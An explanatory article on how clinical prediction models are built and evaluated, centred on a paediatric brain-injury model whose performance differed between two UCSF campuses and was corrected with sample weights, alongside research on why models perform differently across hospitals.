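# Clinical prediction models trained on unequal hospital sites: performance across sites and subgroups, and correction by sample weights

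## Prediction models, hospital sites and sample weights: the basic ideas

A clinical prediction model is a formula, score or rule that uses facts about a patient to estimate their risk of having or developing a condition. Doctors use such models to help decide who needs a scan, a hospital bed or an operation. Researchers build them from the records of past patients, often from several hospitals, because a single hospital may have too few patients with the condition. The hospitals seldom contribute equal numbers, and a model built on the combined records may predict well for patients at the largest hospital and poorly for patients elsewhere. One remedy is to count each patient from the smaller hospitals more heavily when building the model.

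In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) cite more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19, and add that very few models ever reach routine use. A familiar one that did is CURB-65, for adults who come to hospital with pneumonia. It gives one point for each of five findings: confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or more. Its developers pooled data on 1,068 patients from Britain, New Zealand and the Netherlands. Fewer than 1 in 100 patients who scored 0 died within 30 days, compared with about 17 in 100 who scored 3.

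### How a regression turns findings into a risk

CURB-65 gives every finding the same single point. A logistic regression, which Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, name as the usual starting point for yes/no outcomes, estimates a separate number for each finding, its coefficient. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models*, keep to a very simple version of this, in which every finding is the answer to a yes/no question about the patient. The calculation has two steps:

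L = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Each x is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Each b is a coefficient, and b₀ sets the baseline risk, for a patient with no findings. L is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of the outcome divided by the chance of no outcome. The second line converts L back into a risk between 0 and 1.

In an invented model, the baseline is −3 and the coefficients are 1.5 for confusion and 1.0 for fast breathing. A patient with neither finding has L = −3 and a risk of about 5%. Confusion alone raises L to −1.5 and the risk to 18%. With both findings, L is −0.5 and the risk is 38%. A finding that makes the outcome less likely has a negative coefficient.

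The coefficients are estimated from past patients. For any candidate set of coefficients, each patient contributes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the patient's actual outcome. For a patient who had the condition, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model put the risk at 90% and 2.3 if it put the risk at 10%. The computer searches for the coefficients that minimize the sum of the penalties. Each patient enters that sum once, so a hospital that supplies three quarters of the patients also supplies three quarters of the terms. If a finding is related to risk differently at that hospital than at a smaller one, the coefficients will be close to those that suit the larger hospital.

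### Judging the predictions

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through one example in full: ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In the paper's data, 434 of 894 women had a malignant tumour. The prevalence, which is the share of patients in a group who have the outcome, was therefore 49%.

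Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve, also known as the c statistic). This is the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Suppose two patients with a disease have predicted risks of 30% and 10%, and three patients without it have 20%, 5% and 2%. The patient with the disease has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A model that ranks no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. ADNEX reached 0.91. What counts as a high AUC depends on the field. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, note that 0.8 may count as high in one field and 0.6 in another, where prediction is harder.

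The AUC depends only on the order of the patients by predicted risk. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would not change the AUC, even though a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then have a predicted risk below 1%.

The AUC does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the condition. ADNEX was less well calibrated than its AUC would suggest. The women had 23% more cancers than the sum of its predicted risks, so on average the risks were too low. Conversely, a model that gave every one of those women a risk of 49% would be right on average but could not tell them apart, and its AUC would be 0.5.

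A model can be right on average and still be wrong for some groups of patients. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients, and the number of deaths was within about 1% of the number predicted. But the model overestimated risk for patients with predictions above 20%, and for those with the highest predictions, the true risk was 5 to 30 percentage points lower. They doubt this error would do much harm, since doctors would probably treat high-risk and very high-risk patients the same way. Errors can also cancel out between hospitals, when predicted risks are too high at one and too low at another, and those errors are harder to dismiss.

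To act on a risk, a doctor needs a threshold, a level at or above which the patient gets the scan or the operation. For ADNEX a common choice is 10%. Choosing 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for every one that a patient with cancer needed, so it is a medical judgement about harms, and Van Calster and colleagues object to picking thresholds by statistical optimisation. At 10%, the 894 women fell out like this:

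| | Risk of 10% or more | Risk below 10% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumour | 414 | 20 | 434 |
| Benign tumour | 164 | 296 | 460 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags (414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag (296 of 460, or 64%). The false negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model misses (20 of 434, or about 5%), and always equals 100% minus the sensitivity. Raising the threshold would spare some women with benign tumours a major operation but miss more cancers.

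Riley and colleagues consider sensitivity and specificity less relevant for prediction models than the quality of the predicted risks, because both require splitting patients into a high-risk and a low-risk group. This is a good reason not to judge a model on these two measures alone. But where a hospital does use a fixed threshold, a higher false negative rate means more patients with the condition are sent home, so people can easily see why a difference in this rate between two hospitals is hard to justify.

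### Training data, test data and pooled hospitals

Researchers use training data to estimate a model's coefficients and validation data to choose between versions of the model. Feng and colleagues, for instance, fit several candidate models on the training data and keep the one with the best AUC on the validation data. Researchers should keep test data out of both steps so that they can measure how well the finished model performs on new patients.

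The term "validation" can confuse newcomers. In medical journals it usually means the final evaluation of a model, and "external validation" means evaluation on new data, often from another place or period. Collins and colleagues complain that "validation" is ill defined and that calling a model "validated" makes it sound approved.

Models need to be tested on separate data because they can fit chance patterns in their training data, which is called overfitting. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with a trial of 20,207 injured patients, of whom 3,089 died. They drew random subsets of 200 to 10,000 patients, repeating this 500 times, and fitted a model to each subset using four real predictors and ten columns of random noise. With all the patients, the AUC was 0.815. With small subsets, the AUC on the model's own training data ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average much too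 high. This overestimate shrank as the subsets grew.

Pooling hospitals provides more patients, and above all more patients with the outcome, which makes the coefficients steadier. It also adds variety, because the model draws at least some information from each hospital. Collins and colleagues therefore advise against setting aside some hospitals purely for testing, which they call a missed opportunity to build a model that works more widely. They also object to random splitting, since it leaves too few patients for both building and testing. They prefer methods that reuse the data, such as cross-validation, in which the researchers divide the patients into, say, ten groups, build the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and rotate until each group has served once as the test group.

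When the data come from several hospitals, random splitting and random cross-validation can miss poor performance at the smaller ones. If three quarters of the patients come from one hospital, about three quarters of each random test group will too, so a good result mostly reflects performance at that hospital.

That matters because hospitals differ in case mix, which covers their patients' characteristics, how ill they are and how common the condition is among them. A specialist centre that receives the worst injuries from a whole region has a different case mix from a general emergency department nearby. Research data also have a case mix. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a large research cohort restricted to people aged 40 to 69, which leaves open how a model would perform in younger or older people. Even the AUC depends on case mix, because patients are easier to rank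 when some are gravely ill and others barely hurt than when they are all much alike. Collins and colleagues expect performance to vary between centres.

### Two kinds of imbalance

A "site" here is any hospital, campus or clinic that contributes patients to the data. Site imbalance means that sites contribute very different numbers of patients. It is common and does not by itself make a model perform poorly. The ISARIC 4C model, which predicts whether adults with covid-19 will deteriorate, drew on 74,944 patients from nine regions of the United Kingdom, and the largest region had about five times as many patients as the smallest. Its developers left out each region in turn, rebuilt the model on the other eight and tested it on the missing one. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. This suggests that the relation between patients' findings and the outcome was similar enough across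 regions that the imbalance had little effect on how well the model ranked patients by risk.

Outcome imbalance is a different problem, in which one outcome is much rarer than the other. The literature on "class imbalance" is about this problem. If 1 patient in 100 has a disease, a model that declares everybody healthy is correct 99% of the time but identifies none of the patients with the disease. A common response is to balance the outcomes before fitting the model, by discarding patients without the disease or duplicating patients with it.

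van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested whether that helps. They took 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, 20% of them malignant, and fitted models to the original training data and to three artificially balanced versions of it. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 whichever version they used. The risks, however, became far too high after balancing. By their figures the odds were too high by a factor of roughly four, which would turn a true risk of 20% into something like 50%. Balancing did raise the sensitivity at a threshold of 50%, but lowering the threshold on the untouched model achieved much the same. They conclude that outcome imbalance "is not a problem in itself".

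It would be a mistake to carry that verdict over to sites. Duplicating patients with the disease tells the fitting procedure that the disease is more common than it is, which mostly shifts the baseline. Duplicating patients from a small hospital changes whose findings shape the coefficients, and if findings carry different information at the two hospitals, the ranking itself can change. The data of Feng and colleagues show how independent the two imbalances are. For a model of traumatic brain injury in children, they began with 400 children who had the injury and 400 who did not, a perfectly balanced outcome, while one campus of the hospital supplied three times as many patients as the other. (Equal numbers of sick and healthy children are a convenience of the study design. In a real emergency department the injury is much rarer, so raw risks from such a model run too high until someone corrects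 the baseline.)

If the condition is more common at the small hospital, giving that hospital more weight also raises the condition's apparent prevalence in the data, and so raises the predicted risks.

### What a sample weight does

A sample weight is a number that sets how much one patient's error counts when fitting or evaluating a model. A weight of 2 counts a patient as if they appeared twice in the records, so a penalty of 2.3 enters the sum as 4.6. The *Glossary of Common Terms and API Elements* for scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, explains sample weights the same way. Weights need not be whole numbers, and for many methods only their proportions matter, so weights of 1, 2 and 3 have the same effect as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

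Sample weights are easy to confuse with coefficients, which machine-learning engineers often call weights too. A coefficient applies to a finding, and the doctor uses it for every new patient. A sample weight applies to a past patient and is no longer needed once the model is built, so the doctor at the bedside never sees it.

Sample weights can be used in fitting a model, in evaluating it, or in both. Weights in fitting change the model, while weights in evaluation change only how much each patient counts towards the performance score, so that a small hospital can count as much as a large one. Neither use adds information. If a hospital contributed only ten children with a brain injury, a weight of 3 still leaves data on only ten children, but each counts three times in the fitting, which also magnifies the effect of anything unusual about them.

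Feng and colleagues ran into the problem that such weights are meant to solve, a pooled model that performs better at one site than at another. The third version of their brain-injury model had an overall AUC of 0.90, and its findings made sense to the clinician on the team. But when they looked at the two campuses separately, the AUC was 0.93 at the one that had supplied most of the children and 0.71 at the other.

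## A brain-injury rule at two campuses of one children's hospital

The AUC was 0.93 at the Oakland campus and 0.71 at the Mission Bay campus in San Francisco. Both belong to the children's hospitals of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The model was meant to help emergency doctors decide which children need a CT scan after a blow to the head. Skipping the scan can mean missing a brain injury, but the radiation can cause cancer.

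The most widely used rule for this decision comes from PECARN, an American research network for paediatric emergency care. Its study enrolled 43,904 children at 25 emergency departments, according to *Validation of the Scandinavian guidelines for initial management*. *Pediatric head trauma algorithm for head CT decision-making in the emergency department* explains that the rule classes children aged 2 to 15 as low risk only if they have none of six warning signs: altered mental status, loss of consciousness, a serious injury mechanism, vomiting, severe headache and signs of a fracture at the base of the skull. Younger children have a separate list. The rule misses very few serious injuries, but many children without a serious injury also have a warning sign. Feng and colleagues wanted a five-question model that would spare more of these children a scan.

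### The records and the AI agent

The 400 children with a brain injury (cases) and the 400 without one (controls) came from emergency visits between March 2014 and December 2024. All had a diagnosis code for head trauma or brain injury. The predictors came from the notes of triage nurses, ward nurses and doctors. To keep scan results out of the predictors, the team used only the history and examination part of the doctors' notes. For children who had a scan, they used only the nurses' notes time-stamped before the scan.

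An AI agent, a large language model that can run statistical software, turned the notes into yes/no questions. It listed key phrases from each child's notes and fitted a simple model to find which phrases were associated with brain injury. It used the strongest phrases to propose questions such as "Does the note mention the patient experiencing a headache?" and answered each question for every child. It then went through the model's five question slots one at a time. For each slot, it fitted a logistic regression on the training data with each of several candidate questions, and kept a candidate if it raised the AUC on the validation data. The agent made ten such passes, so it considered every slot at least once.

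The method simplifies and speeds up the one in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024), by five of the same researchers. In the earlier method, a language model works through the questions without human reviewers. In the new version, a paediatric emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists reviewed the results after each full search and changed the agent's instructions, the data or the code. Each review took one to two hours. UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026) reports a total of under eight hours for work that often takes months.

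### Three rounds before anyone compared the campuses

Round 1 gave an AUC of 0.92, which surprised the team, and two of its five questions explained part of this result. One asked whether the note mentioned a Glasgow Coma Scale score, a standard bedside measure of consciousness. The answer depends more on how staff write notes than on the child's condition. Another asked about a brain bleed, which doctors normally learn of only from the scan. Half of the children whose notes mentioned a bleed had arrived from another emergency department with a diagnosis or scan results, and for others the result had entered the notes despite the time filter. The team removed all these children, which left 304 cases, and told the agent to ask only about the patient. On the cleaned data, the round 1 model's AUC fell to 0.88.

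The round 2 model reached an AUC of 0.90, but it treated a normal coma score in a child aged two or older as evidence of higher risk. For round 3, the data scientists allowed a question into the model only if its coefficient had the sign that the language model expected on medical grounds. The AUC stayed at 0.90, and every coefficient now had the expected sign.

By the usual standards the model was finished. The team ran one more check, on each campus separately, and found the gap.

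### One question decided the ranking

In round 3 the coefficient for loss of consciousness was 4.34, far larger than any other. The coefficients for the remaining questions were 1.41 for a history of mild brain injury, 1.21 for a swelling at the back of the head, 1.07 for changes in vision and −0.53 for intact memory.

A child who had lost consciousness scored at least 4.34 − 0.53 = 3.81 above the baseline, even with memory intact and no other warning sign. A child who had not lost consciousness scored at most 1.41 + 1.21 + 1.07 = 3.69 above it. The model therefore ranked every child who had lost consciousness above every child who had not, and the other four questions only affected the order within each group.

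That worked well at Oakland, where loss of consciousness separated injured from uninjured children very well, but not at Mission Bay. Three quarters of the children came from Oakland, so the fitting and the search had both mostly favored what worked there.

Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the two campuses' roles. Oakland is a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay, and a top-level trauma centre that takes referrals of badly injured children from other hospitals. Mission Bay offers highly specialised care, but they write that its emergency department sees a broader population.

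The hospitals' own descriptions fit this explanation. UCSF Benioff Children's Hospitals' *Trauma Care Center* describes Oakland as one of only six paediatric trauma centres of its level in California, receiving critically injured children from as far away as Nevada. San Francisco's only trauma centre is a third hospital, according to UCSF's *Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital and Trauma Center*, so many of the city's worst injuries presumably go there rather than to Mission Bay. But Mission Bay also takes severe cases, and UCSF advertises a rooftop helipad there for critically ill children from all over Northern California. The team calls its explanation clinically plausible but did not test it, and a difference in how the two staffs write their notes could produce a similar gap.

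### Round 4: equal weight for each campus

For the last round, the data scientists changed the code to accept sample weights and weighted the two campuses equally. Because there were three Oakland children for every Mission Bay child, equal weighting means each Mission Bay child counts about three times as much as an Oakland child. The main text does not give the actual weights or state whether injured and uninjured children at the same campus had the same weight.

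The published article and the preprint of January 2026 give the same AUCs for rounds 3 and 4, with one exception:

| AUC | Round 3 | Round 4, preprint | Round 4, published article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both campuses together | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Oakland | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Mission Bay | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Performance improved considerably at Mission Bay and showed no loss at Oakland to two decimal places. The gain at Mission Bay was 0.09 in the preprint and 0.15 in the article, which does not explain the change. Both versions list the same five questions with the same coefficients, so the model seems to be the same and only its measured performance differs.

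Four of the five questions were new, and the fifth had new wording:

| Round 3 | Coefficient | Round 4 | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of consciousness | 4.34 | Unconsciousness | 1.58 |
| History of mild brain injury | 1.41 | Altered mental status | 0.73 |
| Swelling at the back of the head | 1.21 | Headache | 0.25 |
| Vision changes | 1.07 | Head trauma | 0.08 |
| Memory intact | −0.53 | Normal gait | −0.22 |

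The question about head trauma looks odd in a model for children with head injuries, and the answer was yes for 95% of them. The rest were mostly children without a reliable history, such as an abandoned child who staff suspected had fallen unwitnessed. The question has a coefficient of 0.08, so it hardly affects the prediction. Altered mental status and loss of consciousness are also in the PECARN rule, which includes headache only when it is severe. The team highlights normal gait as the more novel finding.

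The weights cut the coefficient for loss of consciousness from 4.34 to 1.58, but the model still ranks every child who lost consciousness above every child who did not. In round 4, a child who lost consciousness scores at least 1.58 − 0.22 = 1.36, and a child who did not scores at most 0.73 + 0.25 + 0.08 = 1.06. The other coefficients shrank too, so loss of consciousness counts for slightly more than before relative to the other four questions combined. The smaller coefficient therefore does not show that the weights corrected the model by reducing its reliance on loss of consciousness.

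The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so the smaller coefficient cannot by itself explain the gain at Mission Bay. Either the four new questions rank the children better within the two groups, or the new wording picks out a different set of children. Round 3 asked about "loss of consciousness" and round 4 about "unconsciousness", and a child who blacked out for a second might count under one and not the other. This reasoning assumes yes-or-no answers, but the sample prompt in Feng and colleagues' preprint also allowed a probability such as 0.5, so it may not hold for a few ambiguous notes.

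The smaller coefficient does change the predicted risk. In round 3, a loss of consciousness multiplied the predicted odds of a brain injury by about 77 (e^4.34), and in round 4 by about 5. The main text reports no calibration for either model, so it is unclear which model's predicted risks are closer to the truth. It also doesn't explain why all the coefficients shrank. The lasso, a penalty on large coefficients that the team added when fitting, may have contributed, because in many programs its strength relative to the data depends on the sum of the sample weights.

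### Did the weights do it?

The team applied the weights both when fitting the coefficients and when evaluating candidate questions on the validation data. A question now had to help at both campuses to be selected, so those that helped only at Oakland became weaker candidates.

Comparing round 3 with round 4 does not separate the effect of choosing questions with weights from the effect of fitting coefficients with weights. The team could have separated them by refitting the round 3 questions with weights, or by choosing questions with weights and fitting without them, but the main text reports neither run. The difference matters in practice because hospitals usually have a fixed list of predictors, so they can use weights to fit coefficients but not to choose questions. If most of the gain came from finding better questions, these hospitals should expect a smaller gain than Mission Bay's.

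Chance is another possible explanation. The search depends on how the data happen to split and on what the language model happens to propose. Four of the five questions also changed between rounds 2 and 3, when no weights were involved. Altered mental status was in the model in round 2, dropped out in round 3 and came back in round 4, and a second unweighted search might also have brought it back. The team ran the procedure several times in parallel with different random starting points to see how stable the questions were, but the main text does not compare weighted with unweighted runs.

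The AUCs are also less precise than their two decimals suggest. The main text does not give the size of the test set, but the percentages in the preprint match 138 injured and 187 uninjured children. If a quarter of them came from Mission Bay, the AUC there is based on about 80 children, and ranking a few of them differently could change it by several hundredths. The shift from 0.80 to 0.86 between the two versions gives some idea of how much it can move.

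The test set was also no longer entirely new, because the page on which the team reviewed each round showed the model's performance on the held-out test data, and the reviews determined what changed next. Four such rounds can unintentionally bias a model towards its test set. The team did not test the brain-injury model on a second set of patients, as it did in the article's second case, a model for kidney injury after surgery. The final kidney-injury model had an AUC of 0.76 in patients from a later period, against 0.73 in the original set.

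### From the sample to the emergency department

The study used existing records and selected children by their outcome. At least 40% of the children in the cleaned data had a brain injury. In PECARN's own validation group, 88 of 8,627 children (about 1%) did, according to the *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury*.

The two figures measure different outcomes. PECARN's outcome was a clinically important injury, meaning one that led to death, brain surgery, more than 24 hours on a breathing tube, or more than two nights in hospital with an injury visible on the scan. Feng and colleagues counted any child with a diagnosis code for brain injury, which is a looser standard.

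Even so, the gap affects how likely a flagged child is to have a brain injury. With its threshold set to catch about 90% of the injured children, the final model had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 81%. In the study, nearly four in five of the children it flagged had a brain injury. If only 1 child in 100 had one, as in PECARN's group, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 1 in 22 flagged children would have a brain injury.

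The new model would still lead to fewer scans than PECARN's rule. Applied to the same notes, PECARN's rule had an AUC of 0.75, a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 56%. That specificity is close to the 54% and 58% that PECARN found in its own two age groups, which suggests that the agent extracted the rule's criteria from the notes reasonably well. At a prevalence of 1%, the new model would flag about 20% of all children and PECARN's rule about 45%. But the new model would miss 9 in 100 injured children, and PECARN's rule 6. In PECARN's validation group, on its own stricter outcome, the rule missed 2 of 88. A doctor who wants a rule for sending children home safely may not accept more missed injuries in exchange for fewer scans.

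The specificity of 81% is uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 88% in the preprint. The round 3 model has a specificity of 75%, with an interval of 33% to 89%. These data are too imprecise to show whether the weighted and unweighted models differ in specificity. The figures also combine both campuses, so they don't show how many injured children the model misses at Mission Bay.

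Testing a model at two campuses of one university's hospitals gives only limited evidence of how well it would work elsewhere. Feng and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that all their data came from a single academic medical centre with its own documentation habits, and that another team might have chosen different questions. They want the model tested on new patients before anyone uses it, and UCSF says such tests are planned in real clinical settings.

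## Why the same model performs differently at different hospitals

A gap like the one between Oakland and Mission Bay is common. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) used records of 50,106 intensive care stays at 46 American hospitals in the shared eICU database. They fitted one model of death in hospital on half of the hospitals and tested it at each of the others. Cross-validation on the first half gave an AUC of 0.854. At the new hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933, and the number of deaths was between 0.56 and 1.43 times the number predicted. Some of that spread is chance, because the AUC at a hospital with 500 stays and 30 deaths has a margin of error of about ±0.09, but a value of 0.688 is hard to explain by chance alone.

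Hospitals can differ in how widely their patients' risks vary, how common the condition is, and how ill the patients with and without it are. Staff may also measure or record things differently, and the same finding may carry a different risk at another hospital. These causes affect the AUC and calibration differently, so checking both helps narrow down the explanation.

### Causes that come before the outcome, and symptoms that come after

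In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2025) argues that the direction of cause and effect determines whether a model's AUC or its calibration changes when the case-mix changes. The AUC depends on which findings are typical of patients with the outcome and of patients without it, but not on how large the two groups are. Calibration depends on the proportion of patients with the same findings who have the outcome.

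Van Amsterdam borrows a principle from the theory of causation, that the frequency of causes varies independently of how they produce their effects. A diabetes clinic sees more people with diabetes than a general practitioner does, but diabetes damages the heart in the same way in both places. He defines a shift in case mix between hospitals as a change in the frequency of causes, with no change in how they produce their effects.

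In prognosis, the findings are usually causes of a later outcome, as when age and diabetes predict a heart attack in the next ten years. A shift in case mix then changes how many patients have each finding, but patients with the same findings have the same risk everywhere. A model that is well calibrated at one hospital therefore stays well calibrated at the next, while its AUC can change. Suppose there are only two kinds of patient, with risks of 10% and 50%, and the model predicts both risks correctly. Its AUC is 0.74 at a hospital with 100 patients of each kind and 0.65 at a hospital with 180 low-risk and 20 high-risk patients, although the predicted risks are correct at both.

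In diagnosis, the disease is already present and causes the findings. A shift in case mix changes how many patients have the disease, but sick patients have the same symptoms everywhere. Suppose 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones have a certain symptom. The AUC of a model based on that symptom is 0.80 at any prevalence, but the risk that goes with the symptom changes. At a hospital where half of all patients are sick, 80% of those with the symptom have the disease. At a hospital where one patient in ten is sick, only 31% do. A model from the first hospital would greatly overestimate the risk at the second.

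Van Amsterdam proves both results, but under conditions that real models rarely meet in full. For prognosis, the model must give the correct risk for every combination of findings, not just on average, and the training data must include every kind of patient at the new hospital. Both the AUC and the calibration can change if a finding and the disease share a cause that is more common at one hospital. For example, yellow fingers can help to predict lung cancer because smoking causes both.

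His simulation uses three invented settings: screening, general practice and a hospital. He fits a model in each and tests it in all three. In the diagnostic version, 20%, 33% and 50% of patients have the disease, respectively, and the settings he chose imply an AUC of about 0.76 everywhere. But a model fitted in the screening setting predicts a 20% risk for hospital patients whose true risk is 50%. In the prognostic version, the models stay well calibrated, and the AUC works out at about 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in the hospital. The average risk is 33% in both general practice and the hospital, but the AUC is lower in the hospital because the patients' risks are closer together.

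A lower AUC at a new hospital is therefore a warning for a diagnostic model but may be harmless for a prognostic one, for which poor calibration is more worrying. Van Amsterdam adds that if AUC and calibration both stay the same, the hospitals were probably too similar for a demanding test. So the steady AUC of the ISARIC covid-19 model across nine British regions may be due as much to the similarity of the regions as to the model.

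### How well the argument fits real validations

Van Amsterdam checked the argument against a published review of cardiovascular prediction models. The review gave the original and validation AUCs for 1,170 validations of 342 models. He divided each change in AUC by the amount the original AUC exceeded 0.5, the value expected by chance, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.71 counts as a 30% loss. The variance of these changes was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

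This is the direction he expected, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations tested diagnostic models, 11 in all. Their results could be similar for other reasons, for instance if researchers happened to test the models at similar hospitals. The review also had no calibration figures he could use, so the check covers only half of the argument.

Many models also don't fit neatly into either type. Diagnostic models often combine symptoms with risk factors such as age, which come before the disease, so neither result strictly applies. Van Amsterdam suggests using only causes or only effects as predictors where possible, if developers need one of the two measures to stay stable across hospitals. But leaving out a useful predictor can make the model worse at every hospital.

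There is better evidence that the spread of patients affects a model's performance, though it explains only part of the drop. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a test of 104 cardiovascular models on data from clinical trials, whose participants tend to be more alike than ordinary patients. The median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in the trial data. After the researchers adjusted for differences in patient characteristics, it was 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from the participants' similarity.

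Diagnostic models can also lose discrimination. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, also described by Van Calster and colleagues, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. The models tested had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere. By van Amsterdam's argument, the difference in prevalence cannot by itself explain the lower AUCs. The patients with cancer, or those without it, probably also differed between the two types of centre.

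### How ill the patients are, with and without the condition

A test usually detects advanced disease more easily than early disease, and it gives fewer false alarms among healthy people than among people with a different illness. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on which patients with and without the disease are tested. Doctors call this the spectrum effect. Van Amsterdam lists it as a limitation of his framework, which assumes that sick patients have the same findings everywhere.

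A commercial model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how large the differences can be. Epic, a company that makes electronic record systems, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Lyons and colleagues reported in 2023 that its performance varied across nine hospitals. Epic had by then released a second version, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The AUC of the old version ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and that of the new one from 0.82 to 0.92. The new version was better at every site, but the sites still differed:

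| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC, new version | Median stay of patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 0.7 days |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 1.0 days |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 0.2 days |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 0.2 days |

The AUC was higher at Emory and MetroHealth, the two systems where sepsis was rarer. This may be because half of the patients without sepsis there left within about five hours, and a model can easily tell such patients from those with sepsis. At Michigan and Oregon, more of the patients without sepsis were probably seriously ill with something else. Wong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

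Another possible explanation is that hospitals that keep patients longer also score them more times. The median patient had 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, so a Michigan patient without sepsis had more chances to get a high score by accident. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the same model when using each patient's highest score, and 0.62 when counting every score separately. But the gap between sites remained when Wong and colleagues counted scores separately, with an AUC of 0.75 at Michigan and 0.86 at MetroHealth for sepsis within the next four hours.

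Differences in severity also affect the alarm threshold each hospital needs. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need a threshold of 14 and Emory 37. If both used 37, Michigan would miss a much larger share of its sepsis cases than Emory.

Hospitals whose patients differ in severity often also differ in what they can measure. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* compares children with suspected appendicitis at two German hospitals. In Düsseldorf, 64% had signs of peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, compared with 38% in Regensburg. The ultrasound examiner could see the appendix in 24% of the children in Düsseldorf and 65% in Regensburg. The children in Düsseldorf seem to have been more ill, but a model that uses the ultrasound result would also have had much less information from it there.

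### What staff measure and write down

Clinicians can record the same fact differently even when they follow the same study plan. Van Calster and colleagues describe 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, examined by 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals. Depending on the clinician, between roughly 0% and 20% of patients were recorded as using hormonal therapy. When the researchers followed up, they found that clinicians with high figures had questioned patients more thoroughly, and that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

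The decision to measure something can also predict the outcome. In *Prediction across healthcare settings* (2021), Barak-Corren, Chaudhari and colleagues studied models that predict which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. At one hospital, a calcium test was a strong predictor because staff ordered it as part of a routine set of tests for the sickest patients. At another, children whose height had been measured were more likely to be admitted, because staff measured height mainly before chemotherapy or for severe eating disorders. Neither pattern would help predict admissions at a hospital where staff decided differently whom to test or measure.

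In a study of 288,962 visits to children's hospitals in Boston and Los Angeles and a general hospital in Massachusetts, models trained at one hospital and applied unchanged at another had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.85. The Boston model applied in Los Angeles had the highest AUC, which the researchers link to both being children's hospitals. But the Los Angeles model had an AUC of 0.62 in Boston, so a shared specialty does not guarantee that models will work in both directions. A model trained on data from all three hospitals reached 0.90 to 0.93.

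Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, separated the values of measurements from their timing and frequency. Pike trained models on 7,762 intensive care patients at one institution. Adding the timing and frequency raised the AUC from 0.870 to 0.876 for later patients at that institution, but changed it from 0.819 to 0.818 at 204 hospitals in the eICU database. When every patient counted equally, the average penalty for wrong predictions was about the same with and without this information. When every hospital counted equally, the information raised the penalty slightly, which suggests that it did more harm at the smaller hospitals.

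When Pike trained on the many hospitals in eICU instead, the timing information improved predictions at eICU hospitals left out of the training and at the single institution, even after he cut the training data to 7,762 patients. He concludes that variety in measuring habits may matter more than the number of patients. The two sources differ in other ways too, so his comparison can't isolate the effect of variety, but it does support training on many hospitals.

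Some models learn patterns in a hospital's equipment and procedures rather than signs of the patient's condition. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 among patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, and to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they were also matched for the scanner, the urgency of the order and other details of how the hospital worked.

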